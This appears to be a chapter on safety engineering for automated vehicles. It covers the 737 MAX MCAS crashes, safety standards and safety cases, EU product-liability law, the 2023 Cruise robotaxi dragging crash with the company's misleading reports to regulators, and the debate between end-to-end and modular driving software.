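The 737 MAX, which had no AI, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and this changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software named MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS acted when a vane on the fuselage measured a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

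On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with the trim switch, but a few seconds after he released the switch MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

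On 10 March 2019, a vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing originally limited each MCAS movement to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser angle, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. MCAS could repeat the movement, so the total could be much larger. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and counter it within seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without reproducing a failed vane, which also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude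 alerts. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, so the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they had probably never heard of.

Pilots could sometimes recover from the fault. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the same vane had triggered MCAS, but the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor and reached Jakarta safely.

Simplex works only if the safe controller is safe in every state where it might take over. MCAS was safe only if the nose really was too high. A false reading could make it push a normally flying aircraft into a dive, and it had more power over the stabiliser than Boeing's assessment had allowed for.

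The revised MCAS compares both vanes and stays off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The US aviation regulator allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

Boeing's solution won't always suit a robotaxi. When the vanes disagree, MCAS switches off and the pilots fly without it. If a robotaxi switches off its emergency brake because its sensors disagree about a pedestrian, there is no driver on board to stop the car.

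### Standards for harm with no broken part

The Lion Air vane was faulty, but Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failure at Tempe. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, covers malfunctions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed in 2017 that a car could meet the standard and still crash because of an unsafe decision, and that no standard covered such decisions.

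ISO 21448 fills part of that gap. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. The standard covers harm that occurs when every part works as specified, but the design isn't good enough for the situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun, a person pushing a bicycle across a main road, or a supervising driver who looks at a phone. They try to make known hazardous situations safe and to discover unknown ones, though no test can show that they have found them all.

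ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work and ISO 26262 to AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for a learned model, the data for training and testing it, and monitoring after release. For example, if the training images for a pedestrian detector include almost no wheelchair users, engineers should treat the gap as a safety problem and show how they dealt with it. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document with an initial life of three years, so ISO has until late 2027 to extend this one, turn it into a full standard or withdraw it.

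UL 4600 applies to the whole autonomous product. UL, a US safety organisation, first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. Its central requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600 lists the topics the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a set of sensors or a number of test miles. After launch, the company must keep checking whether the argument's assumptions hold.

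These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes one binding. A company that follows all of them can still build an unsafe car, because the documents mostly govern how engineers work and what they must justify.

### A safety case for one hazard

The robotaxi that turns right past a parked van can serve as an example. The hazard is that the car approaches the hidden part of the crosswalk too fast to stop for someone who steps out. To prevent this, a guard limits the car's speed. If the hidden part begins 4 metres ahead, the car takes 0.3 seconds to react, and it brakes at 4 metres a second every second, then a speed of 4.5 metres a second (16 km/h) is just low enough:

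4.5 × 0.3 + 4.5² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 3.9 metres.

The top claim in the safety case is that the car can always stop before the hidden part. It depends on the first three claims below, and the fourth covers the new hazard that the slower turn creates.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reports every part of the crosswalk that the sensors can't cover | Recorded turns, compared with surveys of the same streets | The recordings include parked vans but no hedges |
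| The guard keeps the car below the speed limit for the distance | A proof of the formula and a check of the code | The formula assumes a level road |
| The brakes achieve the assumed force | Monthly tests on wet and dry roads | Tyres wear down between tests |
| The slower turn doesn't cause more harm from behind than it prevents in front | Simulations and records of test drives | Drivers in a new city follow more closely |

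After launch, the company could count how often its cars brake harder than planned for someone who appears from behind an obstacle. A rising count would suggest that one of the claims is false.

The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe. Leveson has made this objection and prefers analyses such as STPA, which search for ways the system could be unsafe. A British military accident lends some support to her objection. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Many people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

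Bloomfield and Rushby support safety cases and want the people who write them to search for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they resolved each one. The last column of the table lists a few defeaters. This practice makes a weak argument easier to spot, but a team that never thought of the hedge will leave it out of the last column too. An outside assessor with different experience is more likely to notice it.

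### Who pays in the European Union

If the car hits someone anyway, a court may have to decide which company is responsible. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and a manufacturer has to compensate people harmed by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, which would include a robotaxi company that builds and operates its own system.

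If a robotaxi company buys its perception software from a supplier and a defect in it causes the car to hit a cyclist, the cyclist can claim full compensation from either company. The one that pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the cyclist, and neither owes less because a third party's mistake contributed to the crash.

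Unlike the robotaxi company, the supplier can escape liability by proving that the car's defect came from the design of the whole car or from the robotaxi company's instructions. In the example of the child behind the parked van, the robotaxi company may have ordered the tracking delay that its planner did not allow for. The robotaxi company would then probably have to pay, even though no component had violated its specification. The company that joins the parts therefore has a financial reason to find out what the designers of each part assumed about the others.

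The directive also gives effect to agreements in which the robotaxi company waives its right to recover money from a small software supplier. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey of national laws last updated in August 2026, reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

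An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be difficult in a case like Tempe, where even investigators couldn't tell from the log which component was decisive. The directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and good logs would help.

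When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a guard's is, a court must consider any failure to do so in deciding whether the product is defective. A company that sells an emergency-braking component may therefore find it hard to argue that failing to detect a pedestrian was within normal limits. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects in software updates under their control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

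If a hazard that ISO 21448 calls unknown causes harm, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But countries may abolish this defence. Covington found that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and six others had kept it, while Finland's draft did not include it, so the same undiscoverable flaw could lead to compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

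The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover a company's loss when a software agent pays a false invoice, or a job applicant's loss when an agent summarises their file wrongly. Both need to rely on other laws.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and some were late. By mid-August 2026, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws, according to Covington. Germany's parliament passed one in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's justice ministry had published a draft, but that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the rules were due to apply.

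The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026) in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. A year later, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the centre-right opposed them, with the Swedish member Arba Kokalari arguing that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

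## 2023: the Cruise crash and the risks of an automatic fallback

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. The second movement was meant as a safety measure. Cruise had designed the car to pull over out of traffic after many kinds of collision and reach a minimal risk condition.

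Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merges the reports' timelines and adds a safety engineer's criticism. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith objects that Cruise blacked out much of the technical analysis, including how many cameras the car had.

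### From the crosswalk to the impact

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, and both set off when it turned green. The woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
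| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
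| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A wheel problem triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if its software had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. But that was the moment she landed in its lane, so the software would have had to react instantly. A slightly slower reaction would still have helped. From that speed, the car needed a little over a second to brake to a stop, which means losing about 7 metres a second every second. With an order 0.2 seconds too late, it would have run out of room by about 1.6 metres and hit her at roughly

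√(2 × 7 × 1.6) ≈ 4.7 metres a second,

or 11 mph instead of 18.6. The real order came more than half a second too late. By then the software had lost track of her as a pedestrian and was reacting only to something occupying the space ahead.

A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Even drivers who expect a hazard typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond, according to Exponent. Koopman considers the comparison with human drivers convenient, because the industry promotes robotaxis for their better sensors and faster reactions.

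The software had its best chance to avoid hitting the woman several seconds before the impact. Its forecasts for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. But the planner checked each forecast only against the robotaxi's own path, so it did not slow the robotaxi for a likely crash in the next lane. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated.

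The Cruise car had more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its prediction model forecast that she would be out of its way in time. The forecast was correct, but the extra speed left less room to respond to anything unexpected. Koopman thinks the acceleration may have broken a California rule that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to keep the pedestrian safe.

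### How the software chose to pull over

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise described its post-crash design to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. One subsystem detected collisions and determined what the car did next. In many cases the car pulled over, and in others it stayed where it was. The response depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car had made contact, and how severe the collision seemed.

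To work out which side of the car had made contact, the subsystem used the software's last tracked positions of nearby objects. The lidar sensors that supplied those positions could detect only one of the woman's legs, raised and bent towards the next lane, because she was on the ground close to the bumper, where the car's body blocked their view. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the subsystem recorded a side impact although the car had hit her head-on. It rated this as less serious than a frontal impact and ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop.

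The software had also stopped labelling her reliably as a pedestrian, but Exponent concluded that this did not affect the car's choice of response. Cruise's collision subsystem treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person, so it avoided the problem seen at Tempe, where changing labels had repeatedly erased the pedestrian's tracking history. A steady label would have led to the same response, because the software had her position wrong.

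When the robotaxi first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane between it and the kerb, so it had no need to pull over. But the map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and moved the car off about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. With a correct map, the robotaxi would probably have stayed there despite the side-impact error. Exponent regards that error as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor.

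The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. Two seconds after the car moved off, one of its wheels spun because her body resisted the car's motion. The left rear wheel then turned at a different speed from the others, and a monitor designed to detect mechanical problems, not people, ordered a stop, which took three seconds. Without that order, the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

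### A fallback needs an accurate picture too

Exponent found no broken sensor, computer or actuator and no software fault that could have contributed, so the crash fits the kind of harm ISO 21448 covers. Koopman criticizes the term "minimal risk condition" because the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. The term also doesn't cover the danger of reaching that condition.

An emergency stop needs very little information, but to pull over, the software has to know where the lane ends, which space is free, and where everybody is. This is harder to establish after a collision, when people may be on the ground close to the car or underneath it. Cruise's software used the same faulty picture of its surroundings to choose the manoeuvre and to carry it out. This was a common-cause failure, because the error that led the software to choose the wrong fallback also kept it from detecting the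 person the fallback endangered.

Koopman writes that the pullover "undoubtedly" made the woman's injuries much worse. The published reports don't separate the injuries caused by each of the two impacts from those caused by the dragging, so they can't establish which did the most harm. But the dragging was the easiest to prevent, because the robotaxi had already stopped and only had to stay there. Exponent had defended the car's failure to avoid her by comparing it with a human driver, but an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

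### Stop and stay, or clear the road

One simple rule for a robotaxi after a collision is to stop and stay until a person has checked the scene. Another is to clear the road as soon as possible, which was the dangerous choice in the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco.

Stopping and staying put can be dangerous too. Suppose a lorry clips a robotaxi's mirror at night on a fast road, just past a bend. If the robotaxi stops in its lane, the next driver may hit it at full speed. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, as a Waymo car did in Austin in 2026. Before the 2023 crash, San Francisco officials had complained that stalled Cruise cars obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly.

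The choice can be written as a comparison. Moving off at once is better only if

chance that someone is trapped × harm from moving < chance of a crash while waiting × harm from that crash.

Suppose that moving off with someone trapped under the car is as harmful as a serious crash. If waiting for a minute on a slow city street carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash, the car should move off only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 10,000. Nobody could defend an estimate that low just after the car has hit something that its own software has classified as a person. On a fast road, the chance of a crash while waiting might be 1 in 50. A car with a damaged mirror should move off there, because the damage is little reason to suspect that anybody is underneath. These figures are invented, but they show why a single rule for all collisions would sometimes be wrong.

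Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. He also wants the car to stay still until its software or a remote worker has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath it. Cruise's remote workers connected within five seconds, so waiting for them would have done little harm on a street with a 25 mph limit. The car would still need a default for when nobody answers or the worker can't see enough. On balance, staying put is the better default on a slow street, but it may not be on a fast road.

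### Was the crash foreseeable?

Cruise's staff prepared to argue at their first meeting with NHTSA that the woman had been "well past our lane of travel" and that it was unreasonable to expect the other car to hit her and throw her into their lane. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". When engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, he and the chief operating officer decided that the company's overall safety record didn't justify doing so.

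The sequence was unusual, but Koopman argues that robotaxis will inevitably meet accidents that other people start, and must still respond reasonably. In his view, developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He also describes a more ordinary possibility, in which the woman sees the Nissan coming and runs back into the robotaxi's lane. A robotaxi that had slowed for the danger beside it would have been better prepared for either event.

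Cruise's argument also explains only how she came to be in front of the car. Its engineers could have asked what would happen if a robotaxi drove off with somebody underneath, without imagining the Nissan. A hazard analysis such as STPA can start from that state, however the person got there. Cruise also knew of collisions with pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts five in the company's records, three of which caused injuries.

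### Six hours to reach the company

Cruise's remote-assistance workers, who were contractors in Arizona, connected while the car was still dragging the woman. According to notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week later, one worker saw her land on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either worker to confirm this.

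The workers could not have prevented the movement, because the software started it before they connected. Koopman argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. He also found no sign that anyone at Cruise called emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash.

Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise rated it as a minor collision. Several people and systems had information that would have corrected this, but it reached the rest of the company slowly:

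- A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures, apparently to protect the woman's privacy, and they were not in the company's database until about 2:20 a.m.
- The car's full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified staff only once all the car's other data had arrived, at 6:28.
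- At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, an engineer named Matt Wood worked out from remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees.

By 6 a.m. more than a hundred people were in a meeting where the dragging was discussed. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. They decided not to correct their own press statement. Well into the afternoon, staff were still telling reporters that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after the impact.

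That day Cruise also met NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Its staff planned to play the full video and wait for questions. In the NHTSA meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. The DMV later said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop, although most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing the full version. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in either meeting. City officials watched the video without interruptions that afternoon, noticed the car's second movement, and asked about it.

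NHTSA received the full video later that day, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency. A paralegal had prepared them with little supervision from the company's lawyers. The DMV learned from another agency that the car had moved a second time, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Smith judged that Cruise had misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. Cruise's later admission weakens the firm's finding about intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence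 its investigation. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty and required regular reports and quarterly meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). Vogt and several other executives left, and the company cut almost a quarter of its workforce. Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

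### A similar failure at Zoox

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The company told NHTSA that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. A related problem appeared at another company eighteen months later.

On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter hit a stationary, empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, in San Francisco. The rider fell to the ground beside the car, which then started to move. It did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox traced the problem to the car's perception of people lying next to it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a car that was stopped or moving very slowly could lose track of such a person and drive off.

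Zoox halted all its driverless cars while it investigated, although the second movement had hurt nobody. It updated the software within two weeks and recalled 270 vehicles. Cruise had kept its fleet running for more than three weeks after a far more serious injury.

Zoox also has a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff without relying on the main software to keep track of the person. That could have helped in the Cruise crash, but only if the car had waited for the staff to respond. In the scooter collision, the Zoox car moved off anyway. Either the detector missed the impact or its alert did not hold the car still, and Zoox did not say in its filing which happened.

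## From 2023: one learned model in place of the chain

At Tempe and in the Cruise crash, errors passed between components through interfaces that engineers had designed by hand. In 2023 Tesla said it would remove such interfaces by switching to an *end-to-end model*, a single model trained as a whole to turn sensor input into driving commands.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, trace the idea to a 1989 project called ALVINN. The name "end-to-end" covers two designs, as Yoshida explains in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* In a "monolithic" design, engineers train one network without dividing the task. In a "modular" one, they connect several smaller networks and train them together.

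### From camera images to a path

The best-known modular example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. A later survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it organised all the earlier tasks around the final path. Suppose a car running UniAD is behind a cyclist who is about to pass a parked lorry.

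1. One network converts the images from the car's cameras into a grid of numbers that describes the street from above.
2. A tracker keeps a *query* for each road user, which is a row of numbers that it updates from the grid as new images arrive. The cyclist's query can carry her position and speed, and perhaps also the fact that she is glancing over her shoulder, although nobody defined a label for that. Another network builds similar queries for lanes and crossings.
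3. A motion predictor takes these queries and forecasts several possible paths for each road user. It includes the car itself, since the cyclist's next move may depend on what the car does.
4. An occupancy predictor estimates which squares of the grid will contain something at each moment.
5. A planner combines the car's own query with a command such as "turn left", draws on the grid again, and produces a series of points for the car to follow.

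In an ordinary chain, the motion predictor might have received only a box marked "bicycle".

UniAD also has a last step that involves no learning. A conventional calculation adjusts the path to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = a × (squared distance from the planner's path) + b × (closeness to occupied squares)

The engineers choose a and b, which determine how far the car may depart from the planner's path to keep clear of obstacles.

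### How a planning error trains the tracker

During training, the software compares the planned path with the one a human driver took. It then calculates how a small change to each number in the network would affect the difference between the paths, and adjusts all the numbers to reduce that difference. This is *backpropagation*, the usual way to train a neural network.

A chain with two numbers shows how this works. An early part multiplies an input of 2 by 0.5 and passes on 1. The planner multiplies that by 3 and places the car 3 metres to the left, but the human driver went 4 metres, so the squared error is 1. If the early part multiplied by 0.51 instead, the planner would place the car at 3.06 metres and the error would fall to about 0.88. Training therefore raises the 0.5, although nobody has specified what the early part should produce.

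A fixed label blocks this process. A tiny change inside a detector usually leaves the label "bicycle" unchanged, so the planning error can't be used to work out which way to adjust the detector. The numbers in a query avoid this problem because they can change gradually.

Hu and colleagues trained the system on the planning error and also trained each part on its own task, using the correct objects, lanes and movements. They trained tracking and mapping first, for six passes through the data, and then the whole system for another 20, because this made training more stable.

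*DiffStack* shows that engineers can use backpropagation without replacing every module with a neural network. It keeps separate modules for prediction, planning and control, but makes the planning and control calculations differentiable, so errors in their output can be used to train the predictor.

### Straight from images to a path

A monolithic model learns to map images directly to a path, without the named tasks. Hu and colleagues trained one and compared it with UniAD on the nuScenes driving recordings. They also tested a network whose tasks shared image features but did not use one another's outputs.

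| Design | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features, separate tasks | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
| Images straight to a path | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| UniAD without occupancy prediction | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| Full UniAD | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The full system had 44% fewer collisions than the direct one. That supports training the parts together, but also giving each part a defined job. None of the four designs was a traditional chain of separately trained models passing boxes and labels, so the table can't show how much was gained by replacing such a chain.

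The final calculation also contributed some of the gain. In another set of runs, adding it cut the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%, although it moved the paths farther from the human driver's.

Training for the path didn't make UniAD the best at every earlier task. The pedestrian crossings it mapped overlapped with the true ones by 13.8%, against 17.2% for another system, BEVerse. Hu and colleagues accept this because they wanted better plans rather than the best possible perception. The weakness would be more serious for a company that also used the crossing map to check the plan.

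These were *open-loop* tests, which compare a plan with a recording but never carry out the plan. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had not been tested in a *closed loop*, where the car's actions change what happens next. Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the other traffic doesn't react to the car.

An open-loop test can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose a model always steers half a degree too far to the right. At 15 metres a second, the car drifts only 13 centimetres in the first second. The test then puts the car back where the human driver was before measuring the next error. On a real road the drift would continue, and after ten seconds the car would be 1.3 metres off course unless the model corrected it.

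### Tesla's and Wayve's case for one model

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the company's reasons for using one learned model in an October 2025 post, which qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. He wrote that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". When these parts are built separately, designers have to decide in advance what information about a cyclist, for example, the planner will receive, and it can't use anything they leave out. End-to-end training uses planning errors to adjust what the earlier parts pass on.

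Elluswamy's other main reason is that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that a model can learn them more easily from data. For example, a driver may cross a lane marking to give a wobbling cyclist more room, but will weigh that against oncoming traffic. Writing a rule for every such case would be hard.

Training everything together can also keep a planner from compensating for an error in its distance estimates after the error has been corrected, because training can adjust the braking point as the estimates change. Wu and colleagues' *Fixes That Fail* shows, however, that retraining doesn't guarantee an improvement.

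Wayve, a British self-driving company, has built its system around one large network from the start. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the company argues that this network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says one model can learn to drive many cars with different sensors.

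Both executives acknowledge drawbacks to the approach. Understanding AI reports that Elluswamy told a conference Tesla used to prefer separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Kendall told Sequoia Capital that "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that is safe by design but still learns end to end.

### Mobileye's case for separate parts

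Mobileye, which proposed the safe-distance rules described earlier, has published the most detailed case against relying on a single network. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) use the example of a residential street with parked cars. Driving slowly protects a child who might run out, but driving too slowly holds up traffic. They argue that the public should have a say in that choice through regulation, which is hard if the choice is hidden inside a network. They also want engineers to be able to correct a repeatable mistake immediately without making the car worse at something else.

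Their 2024 article adds an argument from statistics. It divides a model's error into two parts:

total error = approximation error + generalisation error

Approximation error comes from a design that is too simple. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede that a list of objects adds to this error by leaving things out. Generalisation error arises when a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A less restricted model has more ways to fail like this, so it needs more data.

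They give the example of an unusual farm vehicle. A car often passes one at the side of the road but rarely has one directly ahead. A network trained to list every vehicle can learn from both situations. A network trained only to copy steering and braking learns very little from the farm vehicle at the roadside, because it didn't affect the driving.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate how much extra data the single model would need by imagining a system with 1,000 rare weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause one failure per million hours. To reach Mobileye's target of one failure per ten million hours, engineers must remove 900 of the weaknesses. A million cars driving for an hour a day would reveal one weakness a day at first, so removing 900 would take about three years by the article's estimate.

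That estimate is too low on the article's own assumptions, because failures become rarer as engineers fix them. When 500 weaknesses remain, the fleet reveals one only every two days. The total is

1000/1000 + 1000/999 + … + 1000/101 ≈ 2,300 days,

or more than six years, even if every repair works and causes no new problems. But nobody knows how many rare weaknesses a real system has, and a larger fleet would find them faster. Separate parts have rare weaknesses too. A detector that has never processed an overturned lorry can miss it whether or not engineers train the planner separately.

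The article also cites a public tracking site's figure of about 300 miles between critical driver interventions for Tesla's 2024 software. The figure is weak evidence about the software of late 2026, when Tesla was running its own driverless taxis.

End-to-end training is supposed to remove hand-written code. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the code, and its bugs, had moved into data preparation, where mistakes may be harder to find. For example, human drivers often roll through stop signs, so Tesla had to take that behavior out of its training data.

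*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* adds that engineers can replace separate components independently. They can also back one up with a component of a different design. Two copies of one end-to-end model would make the same driving mistakes.

### The mixed designs of 2026

By 2026 several companies had combined the two approaches. Waymo's components pass on both embeddings and a readable list of objects. The company trains them with an error signal that runs through the whole system, much as in UniAD, and uses the readable list for simulation and for checking the car's plans.

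GM's *Compound AI* describes a planner that likewise receives both embeddings and readable objects, with guardrails that check its trajectories against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Mobileye's article, also titled *Compound AI*, describes a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms. Mobileye still disagrees with Tesla, but no longer about whether to use end-to-end learning at all.

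Waymo still rejects a pure end-to-end system. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said such systems were "not able to meet our safety bar" at the company's scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would also favour Waymo, given its long head start. The company's accompanying blog post gives no test results for the systems Waymo rejected.

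Waymo's validation layer is based on AI, so it is more complex than the safe controller in a Simplex design. If it relies on the readable list of objects, it can also approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

### What the crash records can and can't compare

US regulators have gathered a lot of evidence about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which requires an attentive driver, but that evidence doesn't show which design is safer.

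NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when glare or dust degrades them and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the driver was warned only immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla's data showed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that an update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

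The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and NHTSA doesn't separate crashes under Tesla's older software from those under its end-to-end versions. The agency also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

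NHTSA's investigation from the previous October, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars drove through red lights, and others entered lanes for oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla acted to address the problem there. This suggests that Tesla can respond to a repeatable mistake, as Mobileye demands, but NHTSA doesn't say what Tesla changed or whether the change affected driving elsewhere.

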